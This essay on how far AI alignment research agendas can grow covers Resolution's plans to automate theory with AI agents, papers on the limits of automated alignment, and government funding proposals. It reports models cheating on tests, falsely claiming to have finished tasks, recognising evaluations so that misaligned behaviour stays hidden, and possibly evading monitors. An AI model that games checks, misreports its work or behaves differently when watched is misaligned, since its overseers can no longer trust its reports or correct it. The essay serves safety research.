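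Another group arrived as a ready-made team. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists its members as Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They will try to create new theory for understanding minds, in the spirit of an earlier team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment non-profit. They plan to recruit more experienced researchers soon, then interns and junior researchers. This partly reverses the founders' original plan and suggests that directors with hiring power may decide that training newcomers is worth their time.

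Resolution has also advertised for philosophers, in *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, and for a chief operating officer who would help Irving set hiring priorities and divide money between research areas. It needs about ten more people to reach 40 staff and about fifty more to reach 80. Hiring those fifty would test absorptive capacity much better than hiring the first 30 did, because fewer of the new hires can come from the founders' old teams.

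### AI agents as extra staff

At AISI, Irving's team tried to bring outside researchers into the field. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Resolution is "pivoting more to the machines", although it will still hire people. ARC is also betting on automation, on a smaller scale, and plans to hire an automation lead.

The founders point out that coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025, so they can now run many experiments, and that frontier models have begun to contribute to mathematical research. An AI recently disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which dates from 1946 and concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

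Resolution's engineers will first write instructions for coding agents, build tests, and set up tools that let one company's model check another's work. People will keep choosing the definitions while agents expand on candidate conjectures, try to prove them, look for counterexamples, and run numerical experiments.

Irving gave an example of the human part. Companies train a model on text, have it generate new data, train it on those data and repeat. He would like a simple mathematical model of this loop that reproduces two strange effects. In emergent misalignment, a model trained to write insecure code also starts praising dictators. In subliminal learning, a model with a preference for owls generates lists of numbers, and another model trained on those numbers acquires the same preference. A person has to decide what the mathematical model can leave out. Irving suspects it could omit reinforcement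 learning, the reward-based stage of training, and still capture the important behavior. Agents could then do much of the calculation.

He thinks theory may be easier to automate than experiments because proofs can be checked. Resolution claims that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and adds that theory and experiment are different filters for bad results.

A second test can greatly increase the share of accepted results that are correct, but it helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. To use invented numbers, suppose agents produce 1,000 results, of which 10 are correct. An experimental test passes 90% of the correct results and 5% of the wrong ones, so 9 correct and about 50 wrong results pass, and only 15% of those that pass are correct. If a theoretical test is equally good and makes independent mistakes, about 8 correct results and between 2 and 3 wrong ones pass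 both tests, so 77% are correct. But if the two tests share an assumption, and half of the wrong results that pass the first also pass the second, only about 25% are correct.

### When nobody notices the mistakes

Shortly before they launched Resolution, Irving and Pfau helped write a warning about automated alignment research, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper assumes that the agents aren't scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of their own) and examines what could still go wrong.

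They imagine a series of AI models in which people and copies of the current model do the research needed to judge whether the next one is safe. If it is, it joins the research on its successor. Each round has to end in an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming, and the danger is that this estimate could be convincing but too low.

Some of the research is made up of what Bowkis and colleagues call crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree on whether the answer is right. Other tasks are fuzzy, because nobody can write down exactly what makes an answer good. People do some fuzzy tasks well, such as recognizing a bus in a picture. The problem is fuzzy tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed. One is deciding what an honesty test implies about a model's behavior in dangerous situations, since nobody can safely put the model in those situations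 and watch. Another is choosing which research directions deserve resources.

Researchers then have to combine their evidence. Suppose you start with even odds that a model is scheming, and ten papers each give a result that is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models acquire their personas. If there is still a 10% chance that this theory is wrong and the papers are therefore uninformative, the probability is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%. That is around fifty times higher, even though none of the ten papers contains an experimental mistake.

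Human researchers make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' errors to be harder to catch. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones people miss. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers might not think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. Copies of one model share blind spots, so a hundred of them are worth much less than a hundred independent reviewers. Agents can also produce more work than people have time to review, and their arguments may eventually become too strange for people to follow.

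Current models already make some of the simpler errors. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

Scientists in other fields recover from bad judgment by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light traveled through a medium called the aether, and physicists abandoned the idea after later experiments and theory contradicted it. Alignment researchers may not get another attempt if they approve a dangerous model by mistake. Agents would so have to make these difficult judgments well the first time, and developers can't train them simply by rewarding answers that people like.

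Developers could instead train agents on an easier task, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the agents also get better at designing new ones. They would still need a way to judge the new tests to know whether this had worked. Debate and similar methods might provide one, but existing protocols mostly assume that a person can judge each sub-claim correctly and that the answers are easy to combine. Neither assumption holds for a large body of correlated evidence.

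Bowkis and colleagues describe how things could go wrong but don't measure how often they do. They suggest an experiment in which non-experts would use agents to work on a problem that other researchers had solved after the agents' training data ended. The experimenters would compare the answers with the known solution. By varying how the teams are organized and how they review results, they could learn which arrangements catch the most errors.

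The argument also applies more strongly to assurances of safety than to evidence of danger. If an agent finds a case in which a debate protocol rewards a lie, a person can check that case without weighing a hundred correlated papers. Irving wants Resolution to value such obstacles as highly as successes, as complexity theorists do. Someone still has to judge whether the obstacle would matter in a real system.

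Resolution cites Bowkis and colleagues in its launch announcement and concedes that automation may not work in time. It plans to rely on experienced people's judgment, have models from different families check one another, and check every area for problems found in any one of them. Models from different families may still share blind spots, because companies train them on much of the same text.

### What automated researchers have done so far

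The most relevant large test of this kind of automation is Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. These behaviors included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief).

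For each failure, other agents first surveyed the literature. Five researcher agents then worked in parallel. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the benchmark or copying answers from a stronger model. Each researcher agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored it. The agents could read one another's results before their next attempt and continued for up to 48 hours.

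Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result. They combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so the agents couldn't succeed by neglecting one benchmark. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 53%, but the geometric mean would be zero. The researchers also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

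The winning methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, with the smallest share for sycophancy and the largest for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the measure of success). For all ten failures, they also improved performance on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with people who had published on the same failures.

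| | Agents | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Five agents for each failure | 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety |
| Failures covered | Ten | Seven |
| Attempts | Roughly 150 scored methods for each failure | 30 ideas in total |
| Time | Up to 48 hours, with a score after each attempt | Up to eight hours, with no chance to revise |
| Hourly cost | About $4 per agent for model use | $150 per person |

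The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. At the rates in the table, five agents cost $960 for 48 hours, plus processor time, and one person costs $1,200 for eight hours.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas. The best of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be partly luck. For deception, Anthropic advertised 85% for the agents and 20% for humans, but the 20% appears to be an average over human ideas. The best human ideas closed more than half of the gap.

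Starting from a researcher's idea didn't help either. Thirty runs that did so performed about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. With a reliable score, a poor starting point does little harm because the agents soon find out that it isn't working and try something else. The agents also stayed close to what they had read. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one published approach.

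In a later test closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The test covered only the same ten failures, and nobody checked whether the improvement would last through extensive further training.

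The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and none became a reported result. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the monitors may not work as well against agents that are.

They chose these failures partly because benchmarks could measure success, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues on the work that benchmarks can't measure. In an earlier experiment on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, agents also had a numerical score to measure their progress, and they outperformed people at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Agents can therefore already do valuable research when someone has defined success. This is compatible with the findings of Bowkis and colleagues, who are mainly worried about cases where nobody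 has.

### Choosing what to prove

A computer-checked proof can still be about the wrong thing. For example, an agent might define an honest debater as one that never makes a false claim. A debater that never speaks meets this definition, and the agent could prove many correct but useless theorems using it. A person has to notice that the definition doesn't require the debater to be helpful.

Real definitions go wrong in less obvious ways. If the definition of a stable argument in prover-estimator debate is too loose, the theorem is false and a proof checker will reject the attempted proof. But if the definition is too strict, the checker can still accept the proof, even though the protocol will reject many correct answers that people need. Someone has to look at the arguments that come up in real questions to find out whether that matters.

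Conjectures are easier to test because an agent can search for counterexamples. But failing to find one doesn't make a conjecture important. ARC's contest showed that even a precise target can reward the wrong work.

Irving's proposed model of training would give agents at least a partial target, since it should reproduce emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. Agents could test thousands of candidate models against those effects. Several might fit equally well but make different predictions about superintelligence, and experiments on current AI systems might not distinguish between them.

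Someone would then have to read the candidates. An expert who spent 15 minutes on each of the 1,601 methods that Anthropic's agents proposed would need about 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. A benchmark made most of that reading unnecessary. Definitions have no comparable score, so more agents could make experts' time even scarcer.

Automation could therefore let an agenda produce more while reducing the number of people it has room for. A lead researcher who once needed four juniors to run experiments might need only one, or none. Resolution's plans to spend heavily on compute and hire mostly experienced staff fit this possibility. But juniors become leads partly by running those experiments, so if agents run them instead, the field will need another way to train new leads. Resolution's founders have asked for ideas, such as positions like those universities offer to recent PhDs,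 but they haven't yet announced a program.

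## The four limits compared, and how to estimate a number

Even if AI agents take over the work of junior researchers, somebody will still have to choose the problems and judge the results. The table rates how tightly each of the four limits constrains each agenda. The ratings are judgments, and some depend on old evidence, since the latest public headcounts for Timaeus and ARC date from 2025.

| Agenda | Tacit understanding | Judging which results matter | Compute | Transfer |
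|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | Tight for leads, loose for others: Timaeus hired people without in-depth knowledge of the theory | Tight: nobody knows the true coefficient for any deep nonlinear network | Loose for small models, tighter for large ones | Uncertain: the best evidence is from a model with 3 million parameters |
| Heuristic explanations | Tight, perhaps loosening: 15 months weren't enough for one theorist, but a later visitor found work within two weeks | Loose for random networks, which have a score; tight for trained ones | Loose: most test networks are tiny | Very tight: the newer estimators don't yet work on trained networks |
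| Computational mechanics | Fairly loose: outsiders led much of the experimental work | Tight for ordinary text, where nobody knows the true hidden states | Loose: outsiders can use small networks and open models | Moderate: holds for artificial sequences in open language models, unconfirmed for ordinary text |
| Debate | Loose for accuracy tests, tighter for experiments that the proofs need | Loose for whether judges improved, tight for what that means for the theorems | Loose with prompted debaters, tight for training them | Uncertain: most experiments use short debates between prompted models |

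In all four agendas, the time of people who can choose problems and judge results would probably limit a growing group before compute did.

Money can buy more compute almost immediately, except where experiments need a company's own models or training system. The limit on tacit understanding eases mainly with time, because funders can't hire lead researchers who don't exist yet. Judging results gets easier when somebody invents a better test, and nobody can plan when that will happen. If a toy-model finding is false in large models, neither money nor time will make it transfer, although money can help researchers find out sooner.

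### Two outside checks on tacit understanding

John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions is one of the smallest agendas in Arb Research's survey. He hypothesizes that many different minds, human and artificial, learn to summarize the world with roughly the same concepts. For example, a mouse running from a cat has to track the cat's position and direction but can ignore the movement of each hair. The same summary would be useful to almost anything else in the mouse's situation.

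Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) had to piece together their summary of the agenda, *Natural Abstractions*, from many posts that each added a little. Wentworth had stated most of the mathematics informally, so readers could easily mistake a conjecture for a theorem. Chan and colleagues split the hypothesis into nine smaller claims and met Wentworth to check their understanding, but still warned that they might have misread some of his views. They also wrote a reading guide, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, because newcomers had trouble deciding where to start.

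Two of Wentworth's theorems had been public for about a year and a half before Chan and colleagues wrote out the first complete statements and proofs. Wentworth had said he hoped a mathematician would clean up the details of another set of results, but nobody had. He considered his hypothesis mainly an empirical claim, and three times in 2021 he seemed optimistic about testing it soon, but by March 2023 there had been no major experiment. Wentworth replied that he had run some simple checks on networks that recognize handwritten digits. He also said he didn't yet know the right way to formalize his ideas and preferred not to add formal detail prematurely.

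Some of the knowledge that newcomers lacked therefore just hadn't been written down, and three people managed to write down much of it. One reader later said their review was the first thing he could share that let people understand the agenda from a single post. The reviewers also corrected Wentworth, the agenda's founder, who had called it "basically proven" that a summary with far fewer dimensions can capture whatever matters at a distance. They pointed out that his theorems didn't address the number of dimensions, and he agreed that he had put the claim too strongly.

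But the agenda did not grow much. In a later retrospective, one of the three reviewers doubted that the review had been particularly useful, because people now discussed natural abstractions much less. The reviewer guessed at why. Possible reasons included that Wentworth no longer mentored for MATS, the fellowship program, so junior researchers didn't meet his ideas there, that he was writing less about the subject, and that other research had attracted more excitement. Whatever the cause, a good summary evidently isn't enough to keep an agenda growing.

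The other check comes from medical research. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) measured how life scientists fared after an eminent co-author died suddenly, using 112 such deaths. Scientists normally choose their collaborators, so comparing those with and without a famous colleague wouldn't separate the colleague's help from the reasons for the choice. A sudden death ends the collaboration for reasons unrelated to the surviving co-author's work. The study followed 5,267 pairs of star and co-author, and matched the co-authors with similar scientists whose famous colleagues were still alive. It counted papers, giving more weight to those in highly cited journals.

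Azoulay and colleagues found that co-authors' output fell by 5 to 8% on average after a star's death. The decline took three or four years to become statistically clear, and the economists found no sign of recovery. Output fell by 12.2% among co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, and losses were larger when the star's work was heavily cited. Co-authors who worked in the same place as the star did no worse than others, and the star's connections to funders made no measurable difference. The economists concluded that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas.

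Each star had 47 of these co-authors on average, so a loss of 5 to 8% each adds up to the output of roughly two to four people. That is a lot for one scientist to add beyond their own papers, but the average co-author still kept more than 90% of their output without the star.

These co-authors were medical-school faculty, and most would count as lead researchers in an alignment agenda. The study suggests that an agenda with enough leads could lose its founder and suffer lasting but modest damage. It is much weaker evidence about junior researchers, because it left out graduate students and postdocs. Among the co-authors it did cover, the loss was larger for those earlier in their careers and indistinguishable from zero for those with more than 25 years' experience. People working on a new alignment theory probably depend on its founder more than these co-authors did, because medical researchers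 can also learn from textbooks and thousands of other scientists.

Resolution proposes using existing good judgment to direct more work, much as universities give larger laboratories to professors who did well early in their careers. It also proposes recording experts' choices and using them to improve AI models' judgment, although it acknowledges that nobody knows how to transfer this skill deliberately.

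### Expert taste or measurable tasks

Chan and colleagues could correct Wentworth because he had made a mathematical claim. Most questions about whether a result matters are less clear-cut, and interpretability researchers disagree about how much a measurement can help answer them.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now wants researchers to test their work on proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on present-day models that track progress toward a goal for future models. For example, one group might train a model to have a hidden goal, and another group would try to discover it.

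The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the tool that Levinson used to search for belief states. It had reduced the approximation error, which measures how much of the network's activity the tool fails to capture, but couldn't tell how useful a lower error was. It learned more by building classifiers with the autoencoders. It had expected these to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they generally didn't. The team then gave the research lower priority, and thinks it would have struggled to make that decision with any confidence from the error alone.

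Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic relies more on taste. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to zero because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Lindsey's team weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. This work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. A numerical target could have misled them, since many of the changes they tried stopped the model from mentioning tests without revealing the misaligned behavior.

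Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful before then. Google DeepMind considers his team unusually successful and attributes this partly to great taste and partly to early access to new models, where there is a lot left to discover. It doesn't expect most researchers to have either advantage.

Proxy tasks can also be misleading. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. In the discussion under the post, a critic argued that people can hardly ever predict how a major breakthrough will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had their theories. Another researcher replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.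 In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) still wants to understand networks completely, because that would make it much easier to find out what is going on inside them.

Theory-led agendas also can't always wait for better proxy tasks. If the best available tasks are very limited, Google DeepMind usually prefers to wait until models are capable enough to provide better ones. Resolution wants grounds for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence, so some of its work will have to depend on taste.

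Proxy tasks are still the better choice for most newcomers. Google DeepMind warns that open-ended exploration takes more taste, and often recommends that less experienced researchers start with a tentative proxy task and change it as they learn. A lead researcher then has to choose a good task and occasionally check that it still makes sense. The newcomers can see for themselves whether a method works, so the lead can supervise more projects than if they had to interpret every result.

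### Testing for transfer before a group expands

A large budget makes it easier to test for transfer, since researchers can repeat a toy experiment on bigger models as soon as it works. Google DeepMind doesn't expect open-ended exploration to be productive in toy models or in language models as small as GPT-2 Small. It thinks researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that won't appear in frontier models, and it asks for a stronger justification for such projects. But it would welcome a complicated method from singular learning theory that verifiably worked.

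This standard would rule out many of the experiments in the four agendas, and it is too strict for the early stages of a theory. Simplex needed a tiny network to find out whether belief states existed. But the standard is sensible for expansion. Before an agenda grows from three toy-model projects to thirty, it should have at least one finding that holds in a large model.

### An illustrative estimate

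If the time of lead researchers runs out first, you can make a rough estimate of how many people an agenda can use:

people = leads × (review hours per lead ÷ review hours per project) × people per project

Suppose an agenda has three leads who each spend 10 hours a week reviewing other people's work, for a total of 30 hours. If each project needs three hours of review a week, the leads can look after 10 projects. With two to four people on each project, the agenda has room for 20 to 40 people besides the leads.

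All of these inputs are invented. Three hours might cover an hour each for meeting, reading drafts and results, and thinking about what to do next. The estimate is useful mainly because you can change one assumption at a time and see how the total changes.

| Assumption changed | Total review hours per week | Hours per project | Projects | People besides the original leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
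| None | 30 | 3 | 10 | 20–40 |
| AI agents triple each team's output | 30 | 9 | About 3 | 7–13 |
| A scoring rule halves review time | 30 | 1.5 | 20 | 40–80 |
| One researcher in five becomes a lead after two years | 70–110 | 3 | 23–37 | 51–155 |

If AI agents let each team produce three times as much and the leads still review all of it, the leads can supervise only a third as many teams. The amount of reviewed work stays the same, but fewer people produce it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current models already produce convincing but false proofs. If each result also took 50% longer to check, there would be room for only four to nine people. Agents could also help the leads review, or teams could discard most of their results before sharing them. Gillen, whose group joined Resolution partly to speed up its research with AI, wrote that it wasn't clear how much AI would help.

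A scoring rule that halves review time doubles the number of people the agenda can use. ARC's contest has such a rule, though only for random networks. If agents tripled output and a scoring rule halved the review time per result, a project would take 4.5 hours of review a week, and the agenda could use 13 to 27 people. The rule would have to cut review time per result by two-thirds just to offset the extra output.

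**New leads.** If one in five of the 20 to 40 researchers becomes a lead, the agenda gains four to eight leads, for a total of 7 to 11. They can supervise 23 to 37 projects, which have room for 47 to 147 people. Including the new leads, the range is 51 to 155. This assumes that nobody leaves and that each new lead also spends 10 hours a week on reviews. If only one in twenty becomes a lead, the range is 28 to 69.

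How fast juniors become leads therefore matters more over two years than either of the other changes, but nobody has measured it. Timaeus named research training as a primary focus, alongside research, when it launched. When it merged into Resolution less than three years later, it had perhaps three to five leads, including some it had hired or started with.

### Compared with real teams

With three to five leads, the estimate would have given Timaeus room for 20 to 67 other people, but Timaeus planned for about twelve staff in total. If two of ARC's four permanent researchers counted as leads in 2025, the estimate would allow 13 to 27 others, but ARC had at most five others. Simplex's two founders could also supervise 13 to 27 people by this method, and Simplex had at least eight researchers in 2026, plus outside collaborators.

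Real teams have therefore mostly been smaller than the estimate. Lack of money could explain this for Timaeus, at least in its first year, but it is a poor explanation for ARC, which offered high salaries and paused hiring anyway. Three hours of supervision a week was probably far too little for someone trying to learn ARC's plans at the time. If a project needed ten hours, two leads could supervise two projects with four to eight people in total, which is close to ARC's size.

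With the original assumptions, each lead can support about 7 to 13 people, so Resolution would need about six leads for its target of 40 to 80 staff. That looks feasible if most of its six initial research areas get their own director. Some staff will work on operations or security and won't need scientific review, and Resolution prefers experienced researchers, who should need less of a director's time. But six directors would be a large share of the people who could do the job, and the projects would have to stay within their expertise.

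### What the estimate leaves out

The formula estimates how many people's work someone can supervise, but it doesn't measure whether that work brings the theory closer to being useful. It also leaves out the research that leads give up in order to review. A lead who reviews for ten hours a week has ten fewer hours for original work, and in an agenda with three leads, that work might be more valuable than another project.

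The formula also assumes that every project needs a lead's approval, but some newcomers do better by starting their own line of research. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happened to fields after an eminent life scientist died early. The star's collaborators published less in the field, but people who had never worked with the star published more. The working paper put that increase at 8.6% on average, across the subfields of 452 scientists. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. The economists think outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's leaders while those leaders are alive.

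A founder's taste can therefore keep good ideas out as well as bad ones. This nearly happened once in singular learning theory, where Wei and Lau might have worked on something else if they had needed Murfet's approval to try their estimator. An agenda should probably keep some places for people whose projects the leads don't find promising. Those people need little supervision, so the formula doesn't limit their number. But many of their projects will fail, and someone has to notice the few that work.

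### Whether small groups are a fair test

Almost all the evidence about these limits comes from groups of fewer than fifteen people, many of them short of money. These groups might have stayed small for reasons that a large budget would remove. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* argues that the enormous gap in capital between non-profits and AI companies has long held safety research back. Resolution's founders expect the gap to narrow, perhaps with a lot of new money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public.

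Money could change several numbers in the estimate. Leads in small groups raise funds, manage staff and sometimes write code. If hiring a chief of staff and a few engineers let each of three leads spend 15 hours on reviews instead of 10, the agenda would have room for 30 to 60 people. A secure budget also makes it easier to recruit senior people, who are reluctant to leave permanent jobs for an organization with short-term funding. A larger organization can also pay someone to write down what the founders know, which Chan and colleagues had to do for Wentworth as outsiders.

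Mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of networks, has already grown this fast. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said it had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Anyone who studied the field when it was small would probably have underestimated how many people it could absorb. Those hundreds have produced useful work, including the methods that Lindsey's team used on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet Nanda, one of the field's founders, now thinks its most ambitious aim, a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, is probably dead. The extra people made the field much more productive but did not bring that aim within reach.

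The argument from poverty is most convincing for singular learning theory, computational mechanics and debate, where outsiders have already produced good experiments with little money. It is weakest for ARC's problem of learned structure, where a larger staff would help only if one of the new people had the missing idea. Hiring more people raises the chance of that, but nobody knows by how much.

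## What the limits imply for a large government program

No other funder can spend as much as a government, so a government could find out fairly quickly whether alignment groups are small mainly because they lack money. Advocates of a large government program usually cite the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. Lawfare puts each at about 0.4% of US economic output a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. At $400,000 per person, the cost assumed for Resolution, 1% of that would pay for 2,500 people a year. The seven theory-led agendas in Arb Research's survey had at most 233 people.

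### Calls for a Manhattan Project

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, called for billion-dollar efforts on the scale of the Moon landing or Operation Warp Speed, the US program that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. He estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers in the world and at least 100,000 people working on machine learning. He thought the problem was solvable and that slow progress proved little because so few people had tried, but an effort that small can't show that the problem is solvable either.

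The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) sets out a more detailed plan. Officials would bring the leading AI companies into a joint venture and make them collaborate on alignment. The riskiest training runs would take place in government data centers disconnected from outside networks. Academics could study the inner workings of large models, and the government would get a cloud service for training its own models.

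The plan sets no headcount, but it suggests spending several billion dollars on models more powerful than companies could profitably build. It puts the Manhattan Project's total cost at $24 billion in today's dollars. That figure is far below Lawfare's because it is adjusted for inflation but not for economic growth. The plan puts GPT-4's training cost at $200 million or less, so $24 billion would pay for at least 120 such training runs.

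An essay in Salon (2023) added the Human Genome Project and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as models. *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment* does give a staff figure of hundreds to thousands of researchers and engineers. The proposed institute would also try to slow AI companies by hiring away their best people.

Later proposals tie alignment to competition with China. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. In *How Trump can make AI safe*, Rosenblatt agreed but wanted the project to pursue many ambitious alignment ideas at once. He runs AE Studio, which does alignment research and might benefit from such a project.

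*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls for a national project that would assess methods of controlling AI before deciding what to build, while moving fast enough to compete with China. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers what should happen if the US government takes over the development of human-level AI. The paper gives first priority to continually assessing how difficult alignment is. Alignment researchers in such a project would be part of a much larger effort to build powerful AI, and their assessments could conflict with its schedule.

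Other writers reject the comparison. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the US government started the bomb project, ran it and understood the science. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

### What governments have paid for

| Program | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission (US) | Over $5 billion of federal money | Using AI in scientific research |
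| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million | Guaranteed-safe AI, now with a focus on cybersecurity |
| Alignment Project (UK and partners) | £27 million, partly from companies and charities | Alignment research in many fields |

The two UK programs total about $116 million, less than Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. Other governments have added a little. Canada is giving four of the Alignment Project's teams up to $165,000 a year each (Brooks 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

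US officials compare the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but it covers fields such as fusion, new materials and quantum computing. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) reports that the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications.

A more likely home for alignment work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department that evaluates AI models. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want Congress to give it at least $84 million a year, and their institute has recommended a staff of 184. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). After Democrats won both houses in November, Wiblin suggested in *A plan for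 how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the money be attached to a budget bill that the president would find hard to veto.

Most of the other ideas before Congress are rules for companies. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and create an agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects bills on subjects such as data centers, model safety and cybersecurity. Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote on December 1, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), that the form of the effort was still unclear. By then, no government had funded alignment research on a scale close to Apollo's.

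### How far the argument for scale extends to theory

Some of the arguments for spending more are good. Lee's *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* estimates that the US government spends roughly $0.1 billion a year on AI safety, compared with $800 billion on defense. If officials believe that AI poses even a small risk of catastrophe, that ratio is hard to defend. The Foundation for American Innovation identifies work that companies neglect, such as training models that perform worse but are easier to interpret. A public program could fund that work without needing to sell the result.

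Aschenbrenner wanted a large program so that it could run experiments on real models. He was skeptical of ARC's approach because nearly all progress in deep learning had come from trial and error, and he doubted that abstract work on decision theory would help. You can accept his case for a huge program and still think that theory-led agendas should get very little of it.

The supply of lead researchers also limits how much of the money these agendas could use. By rough count, the four agendas have 13 to 15 leads, including six debate theorists. If each lead can support 7 to 13 others, the agendas have room for about 100 to 210 people, including the leads. At $400,000 per person, that would cost $42 million to $84 million a year.

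Suppose a government hired 2,500 people instead. If each newcomer took one hour of a lead's time a month, 15 leads would each spend 167 hours a month on them, which is a full-time job. The wasted salaries would matter less than the loss of the leads' own research, since $1 billion is about 0.1% of the defense budget.

A program that size would need at least 180 leads. If the number of leads doubled every two years, growing from 15 to 180 would take about seven years. A government could shorten this by recruiting people who already lead research in other fields, as the Alignment Project does. If a quarter of the Alignment Project's 60 project leaders learn to choose good alignment problems by themselves, they will add 15 leads, as many as the four agendas have now.

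A state could also gain more time for alignment research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which the US and China agree to limit AI development and inspect each other's data centers. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use them, in guarded facilities, to work on alignment for roughly ten years. AI systems would do nearly all the research, but people would first have to judge whether to trust it. At the same rate of doubling, 15 leads would become 480 in ten years, but the pause depends on an agreement that the US and China have not made.

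### What Los Alamos had that alignment lacks

Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory, had more than 2,000 staff by 1945. Its Theoretical Division, under Hans Bethe, had eight groups. If they averaged 10 to 15 people, including those who ran the calculating machines, the division had 80 to 120 people, or at most about 6% of the laboratory. The Manhattan Project employed around 130,000 people at its peak, so the division made up less than 0.1% of it. Most of the others built or ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium.

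On these figures, each theorist at the laboratory had about 16 to 24 colleagues who did something else. This ratio is weaker support for a very large empirical arm than it seems, because the theory was already well developed. Physicists discovered fission in 1938 and achieved the first sustained chain reaction in December 1942, months before the laboratory opened. The theorists could ask for specific measurements, such as how many neutrons a fission releases, and the experimenters knew when they had an answer. No alignment theory has had a comparable success in a frontier model.

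The size of the Los Alamos laboratory helped when a plan failed. In 1944 measurements showed that plutonium made in reactors wouldn't work in the simplest bomb design, because stray neutrons would set it off too early. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, moved much of the staff to a harder design. An alignment program could similarly keep engineers ready for the first theory that works. Until then they would need other useful work, or they would fill the time with more toy models.

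### What the NIH doubling did to young scientists

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, from about $13.6 billion to about $27 billion. Then the growth stopped. Universities had hired scientists and built laboratories because they expected more grants, and applications kept rising. The share of applicants who won a research project grant fell from about 31% in 1998 to 20% in 2006.

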